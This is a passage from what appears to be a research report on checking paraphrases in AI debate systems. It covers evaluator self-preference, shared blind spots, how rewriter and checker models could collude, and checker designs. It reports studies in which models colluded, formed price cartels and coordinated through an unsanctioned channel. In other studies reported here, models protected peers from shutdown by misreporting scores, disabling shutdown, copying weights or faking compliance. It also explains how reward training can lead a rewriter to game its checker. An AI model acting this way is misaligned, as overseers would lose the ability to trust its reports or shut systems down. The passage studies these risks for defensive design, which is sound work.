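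But the large Qwen and Llama models still preferred their own errors by about 20 points. These results come from 20 to 58 questions each, but they are statistically significant and agree with Chen, Wei and colleagues' finding about large models. Self-preference therefore seems real in some strong models, even though most of what earlier studies measured was probably poor judgement.

The control was designed to isolate self-preference, not family bias. If some substitute answers came from models in the evaluator's own family, subtracting them would also remove any family bias. The finding that 89.6 per cent disappears therefore doesn't contradict Awuni and colleagues, who compared how different evaluators treated the same answers.

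The studies also had conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models chose their own wrong answers less often if they wrote out their reasoning first, and least often if they had been trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues used a stricter control and found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased self-preference in Qwen models. They did not repeat the test with models trained to reason at length.

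### When the evaluator has the right answer

A fidelity checker has a text to compare against, which the evaluators in most of these studies lacked. The closest test is in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Models answered reading-comprehension questions, and evaluators marked each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the known correct answer. As in fidelity checking, the evaluators had to decide whether two differently worded texts meant the same thing.

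Ho and colleagues counted a case as self-preference if a model accepted its own answer and all six other evaluators rejected it. They reported these cases as a share of the answers that did not match the reference word for word.

| Model | All six others rejected the answer (%) | At least four of the six rejected it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.77 | 14.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.26 | 1.62 |
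| Qwen 2 7B | 0.63 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.14 | 0.85 |

The larger models showed almost no self-preference, and Ho and colleagues found even less preference for answers from models in the same family. They suggest that a clear reference answer greatly limits bias.

Two of the six evaluators came from the model's own family, so requiring all six to disagree misses any case in which one of those two also accepted the answer. The looser count includes cases in which both accepted it, but it also picks up more ordinary disagreement. Ho and colleagues also had no control like Roytburg and colleagues' substitute answers, so Llama 3.1 8B may have accepted many wrong answers regardless of who wrote them. In that case, the true self-preference would be even lower.

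Evaluators that had the right answer still made other mistakes. The verdicts of the best evaluator, Qwen 2.5 72B, correlated with human verdicts at 0.90 for numerical answers but only 0.35 for occupations. It accepted "hip hop artist" when the reference was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician". When the reference was "actor", it accepted an answer that added screenwriter, director, producer and singer. A fidelity checker that made the same mistakes would miss the omission in the first case and the addition in the second. These errors look like blind spots, since nothing suggests that they depended on who wrote the answer.

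### From answer grading to paraphrases

Ho and colleagues' result is the most reassuring, and also the most relevant to a fidelity checker because it involves both a reference text and a verdict. But the answers in their study were short, and most either matched the reference or clearly didn't. It is harder to judge whether "the trial shows" is an acceptable paraphrase of "the trial suggests", so a slight preference for familiar wording could decide the verdict. Family bias is therefore more likely to matter for changes in how strongly a claim is stated than for altered numbers or names. The faithfulness ratings in *Play Favorites* are a reason for some caution, since at least one model favoured its own text on a task where it could consult the source.

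The figures from Awuni and colleagues are harder to apply to checkers. Their evaluators had to choose between two answers, so even a slight preference could determine the winner, whereas a checker accepts or rejects a single paraphrase. The finding that related models assign higher probabilities to each other's text should still apply, because it doesn't depend on the task, but its effect on a checker's verdict is unknown.

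Goel and colleagues' evaluators gave verdicts without a reference. A checker has the original text and only needs to know what the debater claimed about the drug, not whether the drug works, so shared false beliefs about medicine should matter much less. Shared reading habits would still matter, because having the original doesn't correct them.

Rewriting may reduce family bias later, when a model judges the debate. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a comparison in the same "attractive" style. Llama-3.1-8B's bias towards its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. A neutral rewrite could similarly stop a judge from favouring a related debater's style. But the checker assesses text in the rewriter's wording, which may be familiar to it if the two models are from the same family.

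In the 1,000-sentence example, the checker missed 19 of 48 distortions. If family bias raised the miss rate by 6.7 percentage points, the average in Awuni and colleagues' study, it would miss about 22. At 21.1 points, the figure for stable choices, it would miss about 29. The phi values from Kohli's panel gave 16 misses at the lowest and 31 at the average, so on these figures shared blind spots are a bigger danger than favouritism. The family-bias estimates treat a preference between two answers as an increase in the miss rate, which is a large assumption, and the true effect is probably smaller because the checker has the original text.

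## Could the rewriter and the checker collude?

The rewriter and the checker collude if they cooperate to pass a paraphrase that at least one of them would otherwise have reason to reject. Blind spots and family biases don't involve cooperation. Collusion would be harder to deal with than a blind spot, because two colluding models might behave well whenever they detected a test.

### Three explanations for one accepted distortion

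Suppose the rewriter changes "the trial suggests" to "the trial shows", and the checker accepts the paraphrase. The system's records would look the same under any of these explanations:

- Shared error: both models treat the two verbs as interchangeable.
- Adaptation: training rewarded the rewriter for paraphrases that this checker accepts, and "shows" was a change that got through. Neither model has any aim concerning the judge.
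- Collusion: both models register the difference between the verbs, and both act to put the stronger claim in front of the judge.

Shared error, adaptation and collusion would produce different results under other conditions. If the models share an error, the checker would miss the same distortion even if a person had written the paraphrase. If the rewriter adapted to the checker during training, the checker would catch other rewriters' distortions more often than that rewriter's. Collusion should depend on what the models believe about who wrote the text, who is watching and what would follow a rejection.

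### How training can produce the same result

Buhl and colleagues expect continued training during deployment to limit a dishonest model to the actions that debate doesn't catch. That is a strength if debate catches nearly everything. Training a rewriter against a fidelity checker has the same effect, and the checkers described so far miss a good deal. It would work like this:

1. The rewriter produces several paraphrases of each argument.
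2. A fixed checker accepts or rejects each one. An accepted paraphrase earns a reward, which also depends on how neutral and readable it is.
3. Training makes the rewarded wording more likely. Distortions that the checker catches become rarer, while a distortion that it misses can earn more than a faithful paraphrase if it reads better.
4. After many rounds, most of the remaining distortions are ones that the checker tends to miss.

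In the 1,000-sentence example, the checker caught 12 distortions in the 100 hedged sentences and missed 18. We can suppose that this 60 per cent miss rate is an average over two kinds of hedge. In 50 sentences the hedge is a verb such as "suggests", and the checker misses 90 per cent of changes to it. In the other 50 the hedge is "may", and the checker misses 30 per cent of deletions. We can also suppose that an accepted paraphrase gets 1 point without the hedge and 0.8 with it, because the unhedged version scores better for style, and that a rejected paraphrase gets nothing.

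Strengthening a verb then earns 0.9 points on average, compared with 0.8 for leaving it alone and 0.3 for deleting a "may". A rewriter that maximises its reward will strengthen all 50 verbs and never delete a "may". As a result, 45 distortions reach the judge instead of 18, even though the rewriter seems to have improved because the checker rejects 5 hedged paraphrases instead of 12.

Training encourages distortion here because the reward includes a style score. If the reward counted only acceptance, keeping a hedge would earn 1 point and strengthening a verb 0.9, so training would reduce distortion. But a rewriter's job is to produce neutral prose, so its reward will nearly always include something besides acceptance. False alarms would add to the distortion by lowering the reward for faithful paraphrases.

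Training both models at once and rewarding them for agreement is riskier. If the checker rejects "shows" in a paraphrase, both models get less reward. The next update makes the rewriter a little less likely to write "shows" and the checker a little less likely to object to it. The reward doesn't depend on what the debater meant, so the models could learn to produce faithful paraphrases or to accept looser ones.

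Such drift would be hard to spot because it would mainly affect the changes the rewriter makes often, which cause most of the disagreements. The checker might come to accept every strengthened verb but still reject an inserted "not", which the rewriter rarely makes. It would then do well on a general test of planted errors.

All this is a prediction based on how reinforcement learning works. The closest observed case is Kenton and colleagues' debate critic, which learned to make arguments that appealed to its judge. Neither route requires a model to intend anything.

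### What deliberate collusion would require

The rewriter and the checker can collude in the full sense only if three conditions hold. They need a common goal that a distorted paraphrase would serve. Each needs a reason to expect the other to cooperate, because the rewriter gains nothing from deliberate distortion if the checker rejects the result. They also need a way to coordinate, either through a signal or by reasoning so similarly that each can predict what the other will do. How likely each condition is depends on how the two models are related. The entries below are judgements, since nobody has measured these likelihoods for this pair of roles.

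| | Copies of one model | Same family | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common goal | Likely, if the model has a goal that persists across roles | Possible, through shared training | Unlikely, unless training rewards both for the same outcome |
| Reason to expect cooperation | Strong: each can predict the other from its own case | Moderate | Weak without a history of dealing with each other |
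| Coordination | Needs no signal | May need a signal | Probably needs a signal |

A common goal is more plausible if one of the models is also a debater, because training rewards debaters for winning. A debater that rewrites its own arguments gains from any distortion that strengthens them, and so does a checker that shares its reward. Each would then have a reason to expect the other to cooperate, and the debater could place a signal in the original argument as well as in the paraphrase.

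Copies of the same model can still have opposite rewards, as they do when one model plays both sides of a debate. A designer could therefore have the opposing debater check the paraphrases. It would have a strong incentive to object when a paraphrase changed "suggests" to "shows". But it would also have an incentive to accept changes that weakened the other side's case, and to raise false alarms about faithful paraphrases of strong points.

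### Drexler's argument and the replies

The theoretical dispute is about systems much more capable than today's. Many writers on AI safety have assumed that superintelligent systems would collude against people, which would make it pointless to have them check one another. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued against this in a 2019 technical report and again in 2022. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts the 2019 text, he assumes that every component might be willing to deceive and asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier, each with an opposite that makes it harder. The table's last column applies them to a rewriter and a checker.

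| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Rewriter and checker |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Easier: there are only two |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Harder: the checker can reject a paraphrase on its own |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories or opposed aims | Depends on the models |
| Free communication | Limited channels | Harder: the checker sees only the two texts, though retries tell the rewriter what it rejected |
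| Repeated decisions with visible results | Single decisions | Harder with fixed models that keep no memory, easier with joint training |
| Common knowledge of the situation | No shared knowledge of it | Harder if the prompts don't describe the rest of the system |

Drexler argues that designers have other practical reasons to choose the conditions that make collusion harder. Several different critics find more faults than one, and fixed models give more stable results.

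*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* sets out the opposing view, beginning with three ways AI systems with different goals might still cooperate against people. First, better reasoners should reason more and more alike, so each could predict the others from its own reasoning and keep to an unstated bargain. The post compares them to two suspects who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi in separate interviews. Second, superintelligent systems might inspect one another's code, verify one another's goals and build a successor that serves all of them. Third, they could hide messages in slightly unusual phrasing.

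The post considers all three plausible but unnecessary. It mainly argues that hostile powers often cooperate against a weaker party because they communicate with each other faster and more fully than with anyone else. Rival colonial powers did this to the peoples whose land they divided. A person who tried to play two AI systems against each other would be in the weaker party's position, because any offer they made could be met with a better counter-offer.

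Other critics have argued that copies of a model have no reason to betray one another, and that language models trained on much the same text will share most of their knowledge whatever the designer intends. Drexler replies that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding one that fails doesn't refute him. He accepts that a system may have to treat several copies as a single source of information.

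Much of the disagreement is about whether people can impose and maintain these conditions on systems more capable than themselves. The argument from converging reasoning is weak for a present-day rewriter and checker, because it assumes near-ideal reasoners that model one another in detail. But Drexler's argument is also less reassuring than it may seem, because it relies on many different critics and this system has one. By his conditions, two copies of a model that a developer trains together are a poor safeguard. A fixed checker has little means of colluding if it has no memory, no reward shared with the rewriter and no information about it.

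### What models do without instructions

Recent experiments show that language models sometimes cooperate against others, or protect another model, without being told to. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in two games secret collusion tools that were explicitly described as unfair and harmful to the other players. The agents used the tools whenever this gave them a strategic advantage. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, three buyers and three sellers traded over eight rounds. The prompts included instructions for sending messages and a note that agents could stay silent, but cartels formed anyway.

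These games meet most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion because they have few players, a way to coordinate and, in the auctions, repeated rounds. The players also share a profit if they collude. A rewriter and a checker have no comparable shared incentive unless their training rewards them jointly. Limits on communication can also fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board that July.

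*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) is more relevant to a checker because it tested whether models would protect another model from shutdown. In one scenario, a model scored 20 of another model's outputs against a benchmark. The researchers had designed the data to produce a failing score. Documents in the task showed that a failing score meant the other model would be shut down, and that the two models had worked together before. No instruction mentioned protecting the other model.

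All eight models in the study sometimes protected the other model by misreporting results, disabling the shutdown mechanism, copying that model's weights elsewhere or pretending to comply. They did so more often if the earlier collaboration had gone well. Kahn's (2026) *Fortune* article, "AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down", describes how Google's Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct. A fidelity checker would be doing much the same if it knowingly accepted a distorted paraphrase.

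Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know why the models behaved this way. Possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data and an overgeneralised idea of harm from safety training. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) notes that the study defines peer-preservation only by its outcomes and does not claim that the models have social motives.

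A replication weakens the idea that models are loyal to other AIs. *Peer preservation in LLMs a replication and deep dive* found the same trend as the original study in most scenarios, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the human and the AI received about the same protection.

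A model may still behave slightly differently when it knows that other models are involved. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conformed to a majority 13.3 per cent of the time when they knew nothing about its members, and 17.4 per cent when the experiment distinguished AI systems from humans and the majority were AI systems. A majority from the model's own family raised the rate to 16.4 per cent. Ten of the twelve models conformed more to their own family, but the increase was not statistically significant.

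In Potter and colleagues' experiments, the evaluator protected another model by scoring it leniently, without that model's help. A checker could do the same for a rewriter that wasn't cooperating with it. But the evaluator had information about the other model's record and the consequences of a bad score, which a fidelity checker doesn't need. A designer can leave both out of the checker's prompt and memory, including any statement that repeated rejections will lead the developer to replace the rewriter.

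### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can also pick up a trait from another model by training on text that has nothing to do with that trait. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method, researchers tell a "teacher" model, for example, to be obsessed with cats, and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a Qwen model, but not between models that started from different random weights. They argued that learning from the teacher's output pushes a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher in other respects too.

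Capabilities can pass from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher in *Beyond Owls* (2026) was a Qwen model that counted letters in words with 97.6 per cent accuracy. A copy of the original Qwen model was trained on this teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. Its accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 points in a variant of the method. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control.

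Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models, though it was far weaker. They tested Pythia and OLMo, two groups of small research models, running each kind of pairing many times with different training settings. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the typical size of the increase in those runs.

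| Teacher and student | Runs above every control (%) | Median increase in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

A single comparison like the one with Nemotron could easily miss an effect this small and irregular. The pattern also depends on the training method. In a second set of experiments, the student wrote its own text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs that shared a base model had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues note that developers increasingly use this kind of training.

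Researchers disagree about what causes the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also obtained it by training all of a model's weights. The effect also doesn't always appear. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), two Llama 3 students barely changed. The researchers could still roughly reconstruct the teacher's instructions from datasets that didn't pass the trait to students, so the text contained information about the trait even in those cases.

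Subliminal learning changes a model's weights during training, so a checker that only reads the rewriter's paraphrases can't pick up its habits this way. The experiments also don't show that a rewriter can send the checker a secret message. The risk arises before the checker is used, if a developer fine-tunes it on the rewriter's output or trains both models on text from a third. A tendency to treat "suggests" as "shows" might then pass to the checker even if the developer had removed every example of that change from the training text. This would be a shared error rather than collusion, although it would also make the two models' reasoning more similar.

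The transfer of a habit of reading hedges loosely is untested. Tang and colleagues' experiments used preferences for animals, trees and colours, and this habit might transfer more or less easily than those. Testing the rewriter for the habit beforehand would help only partly. In the experiments that used next-word probabilities, teachers with almost equally strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on where their training documents had stated the preference.

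## What does a checker from another family or with other training buy?

The cheapest way to check a paraphrase is to ask the rewriter's own model again, and the most expensive is to ask a person. Options between these differ from the rewriter in size, developer, training or method. The more a checker differs from the rewriter, the less likely it should be to overlook the same changes. The table orders checkers from most to least similar to the rewriter. Its last column is partly guesswork, because most of the evidence comes from tasks other than checking paraphrases.

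| Checker | What differs | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter's model, new prompt | Instructions | One more call | Changes that the prompt names |
| Same family, another size | Ability | False alarms if smaller, price if larger | Obvious changes |
| Another family | Developer and training | One more call, a second supplier | Changes that only one family overlooks |
| Entailment or classification model | Training task | Cheap to run, but can raise many false alarms | Contradictions, added hedges |
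| Fixed rules | Method | Almost free to run, some false alarms | Numbers, "not", modal verbs, listed hedges |
| Debater | Motive | Delay, tactical objections | Changes that hurt its case, including dropped reasons |
| Human | Nearly everything | Time and money | Implication, emphasis, order |

### Asking the same model again

Checking is a narrower job than rewriting, so a model may find errors in its own work. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking long tasks, explains that the checking pass can focus on one claim, look it up in the source, and follow a list of checks that people wrote after earlier failures. Someone building a fidelity checker would therefore prompt the model to compare every hedge, number and quantifier, instead of asking it whether the meaning has survived.

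Rewording the prompt helps less than using a checker from another family or with other training. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave evaluator models four versions of an instruction that people had confirmed meant the same thing, and found that the verdicts were often inconsistent. But a model whose verdict changes with the wording on borderline cases can still be wrong under every wording on cases it treats as clear-cut.

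A checker that uses the rewriter's own model may also accept the rewriter's errors more readily. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every model it tested on questions about medical images accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. This held even though the researchers hid who had written each answer and adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how easily each model's errors were accepted.

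### Another size or another family

A smaller model from the rewriter's family may be nearly as accurate as a large one. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, on judging whether differently worded answers meant the same thing. Their accuracy differed by 1.4 per cent on average. The smaller model was usually stricter and rejected more of the less obvious rewordings, which would be false alarms in a debate.

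A more capable checker from the rewriter's family can be more likely to miss the rewriter's errors. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems ranging from Sudoku to factual questions and then mark one another's solutions. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

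Lu and colleagues measure a checker's value by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

In the 1,000-sentence example, 95.2 per cent of all paraphrases are faithful, compared with 98.1 per cent of those the checker accepts, a gain of 2.9 points if false alarms are ignored. For the strongest models that Lu and colleagues tested, the gain was largest when the checker came from another family, smaller when it came from the same family, and close to zero when a model checked itself. They suspect that self-checking adds little because these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73 per cent of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1 to 2 per cent for two older families. A rewriter that reasons before it writes may also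 gain little from checking its own paraphrases.

Lu and colleagues counted a base model and its fine-tuned version as two families, so some of their cross-family pairs are closely related models. This makes the comparison less clear.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested model reviews as a developer would test a fidelity checker, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another developer's model raised the figure to 56.7 per cent. The reviews by different models also overlapped less. Both found 41.2 per cent of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 52.2 per cent for two reviews by the same model.

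However, one review of each kind did not do significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from its being a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also excluded one run of Claude's reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and the remaining Claude records lack the raw output needed to verify them.

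### A panel of 21 configurations

Verga and colleagues proposed panels of diverse evaluators in 2024. According to *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), that work showed that several smaller models can match one large one. Scarinci and colleagues, who work at Amazon, built a much larger panel from seven models, each from a different developer and each used with three different prompts. The 21 configurations ran an entailment test on 12,726 product descriptions, deciding whether the text supported a claim about the product, contradicted it, or left it open.

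The configurations' errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, so the 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was still right 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 92.1 per cent for its best member. The nine-model panel described earlier was equivalent to almost as many independent votes, but usually did worse than its best member. The table gives average accuracy over all panels of each type.

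| Panel | Votes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0 |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9 |
| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 91.8 |
| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 93.2 |
| Three models, three prompts | 9 | 93.7 |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2 |

With three votes, changing the model helps about twice as much as changing the prompt. All 21 verdicts cost about 2.3 cents per product, so the whole panel could check a 40-sentence debate for under a dollar.

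The reference labels favour the panel. A program generated each description to fit a chosen label, and the researchers accepted that label without review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened in 88.9 per cent of cases. In those cases the majority was automatically scored as right and any dissenting member as wrong. An expert later audited 400 of these accepted labels and overturned 12, which implies that about 2 per cent of the whole dataset is wrongly labelled. If the best member had given the correct answer in all the wrongly labelled cases, it would have beaten the panel. That is unlikely, but the panel's true advantage could well be smaller than three points.

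The panel also accepted unsupported claims, which a fidelity checker must not do. These errors made up more than a third of its mistakes. For instance, it accepted that a cart had "universal front wheels" when the description mentioned wheels but not their type. A panel might miss a similar addition in a paraphrase just as easily.

### Why family matters more in this panel

Scarinci and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.53 on average within a family and at 0.34 across families, a gap of 0.19. In the nine-model study the correlations were about 0.44 and 0.39, a gap of about 0.05. The two studies define a family differently. Scarinci and colleagues had only one model from each developer, so their 0.53 compares a model with itself under another prompt. The same-family pairs in the nine-model study were two different models from one developer, so one would expect a correlation roughly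 between those for the same model and for models from different developers.

Differences in accuracy probably also widen the gap. The seven families ranged from 76 to 93 per cent accurate. If one configuration errs on 24 per cent of items and another on 7 per cent, their phi can't exceed about 0.49, however much their errors overlap. A single model errs at a similar rate under all three prompts, so this limit hardly affects the phi between them.

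The panel therefore provides good evidence for using a different model as the checker, but much less evidence about whether that model has to come from a different company.

### Models trained to compare or classify

Developers train some small models solely to judge whether one text supports another. One of them, AlignScore, is sensitive to hedges. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 conference papers in more and less confident language while leaving the scientific content alone. They used AlignScore to compare each rewrite with its original in both directions, as a fidelity checker would, and averaged the two scores. They then deleted the hedges and the boosters (words that express certainty, such as "clearly") and scored the texts again.

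| Version | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words | AlignScore | AlignScore without hedges and boosters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.9 | – | – |
| Less confident | 13.6 | 0.7 | 0.895 | 0.935 |
| More confident | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.965 | 0.965 |

Hedges and boosters account for more than a third of the gap between the less confident version's AlignScore and a perfect score of 1. An embedding-based similarity measure scored the two versions almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.999. AlignScore might therefore catch a rewriter that changes "reduces" to "may reduce".

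It is unknown whether the scorer would catch the opposite change, the removal of hedges. The originals contained so few hedges that the more confident version could remove fewer than one per 1,000 words, which left the scorer almost nothing to detect. A debate designer would want this test most, because deleted hedges are the strongest candidate for a shared blind spot.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues regard the rewrites as equivalent in content, but readers may not treat them that way. When six evaluator models reviewed the papers, each scored the more confident version higher 1.3 to 7 times as often as it scored the more cautious version higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0 per cent of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8 per cent only in their cautious one. If a model judged a debate the same way, a hedge that the rewriter added could decide the outcome.

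A small entailment model can also be nearly useless for detecting some distortions. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used one to score summaries of clinical trials against the trial records, and one annotator graded a sample of 51 summaries. The model's scores correlated with the annotator's overall grades at 0.30, but for unsupported claims, the most common fault, the correlation was about zero. The model gave the summaries' sentences an average entailment probability of only 0.16 to 0.25, depending on which system wrote them. A checker that required 0.5 would have rejected most of these sentences, including many accurate ones. A fidelity checker might do better, because comparing a sentence with its paraphrase should be easier than comparing it with a whole record.

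A developer could also train a checker on the distortions that the rewriter makes. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on examples of negation and hedging. Training on both improved the model's handling of negation more than training on negation alone. It also seems to have made the model somewhat worse at arithmetic, but a checker that compares sentences would need little arithmetic.

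### Different designs, the same confident errors

A model with a different design can still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They compared these with cheap evaluator models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at grading essays, dialogues and other texts that people had already graded. The evaluator models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models but were seldom significantly more accurate.

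Rao and Callison-Burch then took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts. The evaluator models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0 per cent of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. More expensive models from the same three developers also repeated most of these errors, as did the cheap ones when they reasoned for longer.

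Many of these errors may be matters of opinion. Where several people had graded the same text, they disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Shared training may also contribute, because the Decider is a fine-tuned Qwen model and the code for preparing its training data uses a close relative of the OpenAI evaluator to label some examples. The one clear exception was a set of learners' essays, on which the evaluator models repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than they would if their errors were independent.

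For a debate system, this counts against saving money by sending an expensive checker only the paraphrases that a cheap one is unsure about. The expensive checker would never see the errors that the cheap one confidently missed. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this arrangement with the cheap evaluator models as the second stage. The arrangement beat the best single evaluator by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when they chose the cut-off with hindsight.

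### Fixed rules

The case for a checker that works by a different method is older than language models. *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* found that mixing types of classifier usually helped, but the largest improvements came from giving classifiers qualitatively different information about each item. A program that searches for particular words similarly uses different information than a model does. It ignores the sentence's apparent meaning, which is often what leads a model to overlook a missing "may".

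A designer could give such a program three jobs:

1. List every number, date and unit in the original and the paraphrase, and report any that appears in only one.
2. Count words such as "not", "no", "never" and "without", and report a difference.
3. Sort modal verbs, hedges and reporting verbs by strength, and report when "may" becomes "will" or "suggests" becomes "shows".

The rule for negation is needed because models usually notice an added "not" in a single sentence but don't always act on it. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gave models questions and then negated versions of the same questions. The models, which included the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their answer in only 28.9 to 62.6 per cent of the cases where they had answered the original correctly. Models of about the same size also vary widely. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026)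 tested seven on entailment problems with negation. Three were right more than 85 per cent of the time on every test, while the other four scored below 60 per cent when the two sentences described different events.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues used a simple version of the third rule. They counted whole-word matches to lists of hedges and boosters from the linguist Ken Hyland. The counts easily separated the cautious papers from the confident ones, but a paper is thousands of words long. In one sentence, a single unlisted phrase can make the rule fail. Changing "is one possible explanation" to "is the explanation" removes no modal verb, and the rewrite that reversed the student's conclusion about self-driving cars did so by swapping two nouns.

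Rules also raise false alarms. A rule that counts negations would flag "not effective" as a paraphrase of "ineffective", though they mean the same, and one that compares numbers would flag "a third" for "33%", which is a fair paraphrase in many arguments. A designer can reduce false alarms by listing equivalents, or by sending flagged paraphrases to a person instead of rejecting them. Training a rewriter against a rule would push it towards wording that the rule doesn't cover, as training against a model would, but a person can read the list of rules and see what is missing.

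### The debater whose words the system rewrote

The other checks differ in which changes they can detect. A debater also has an incentive to look for changes to its argument, because training rewards it for winning and a distortion can make it lose. It is also best placed to say what the argument was and which words were essential to it. Neither advantage depends on how well a general-purpose checker handles hedges.

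Each debater has a motive to report only the distortions that hurt its own side. The debater who wrote the argument should object if the rewriter weakens a claim or drops a reason, but may stay silent if the rewriter strengthens a claim. The opponent has the opposite incentives. The system would therefore have to show both debaters the original and the paraphrase before the judge reads anything, and let either one object.

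The same incentive encourages false objections. A debater might object to a faithful paraphrase in order to get a more flattering one. If an objection lets the original text through, the debater could use objections to get its own rhetoric in front of the judge.

Penalising failed objections would discourage this. Suppose a debater gains 1 point for a successful objection and loses c points for a failed one. Objecting then raises the debater's expected score only if the chance of success is above c / (1 + c), which is 50 per cent when c is 1 and 75 per cent when c is 3. A high penalty also deters honest objections that the debater expects to fail.

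The outcome depends on who rules on the objection. If the fidelity checker rules and treats "suggests" and "shows" as interchangeable, it will dismiss a valid objection, and debaters will learn not to raise it. A person could rule instead, or a model that has to answer only the question the objection raises. An objection can turn the vague task of comparing meanings into a specific question, such as which of two texts is more certain. Belem and colleagues' evaluator did fairly well on that question.

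A debater built on the rewriter's model may overlook the same errors as the rewriter and so fail to object to them. Training discourages this somewhat, because a debater that lets damaging changes pass will lose more often, but only if the damage affects enough debates to influence training.

### A human reader

People and machines tend to make different mistakes. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) compared their decisions in six domains. In five, two people agreed with each other more than a person agreed with a machine. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from the pair's accuracy alone and 1 is complete agreement, the typical difference between human-human and human-machine agreement ranged from 0.09 for detecting deepfakes to 0.70 for forecasting. In the sixth domain, predicting whether offenders would be rearrested, people agreed slightly more with the machine than with each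 other.

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that when an image classifier was paired with a human, at least one of the two was right more often than when it was paired with another machine. In classification, that rate is only an upper limit on the pair's accuracy, because someone still has to know which partner to believe. A pair of checkers can reach this limit in catching distortions, since the system can reject a paraphrase whenever either one objects. But the system will then also reject every accurate paraphrase that either checker wrongly flags.

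Neither study involved paraphrases, and human readers are not a perfect standard for judging them. Belem and colleagues' 129 readers often disagreed about whether a rewrite had changed a claim's certainty. People are also too slow to check every paraphrase while a model trains on many thousands of debates. At 20 seconds a sentence, checking 1,000 sentences would take more than five and a half hours. People are more useful for ruling on objections, checking the sentences that a debate's outcome depends on, and doing the audits described in the next section.

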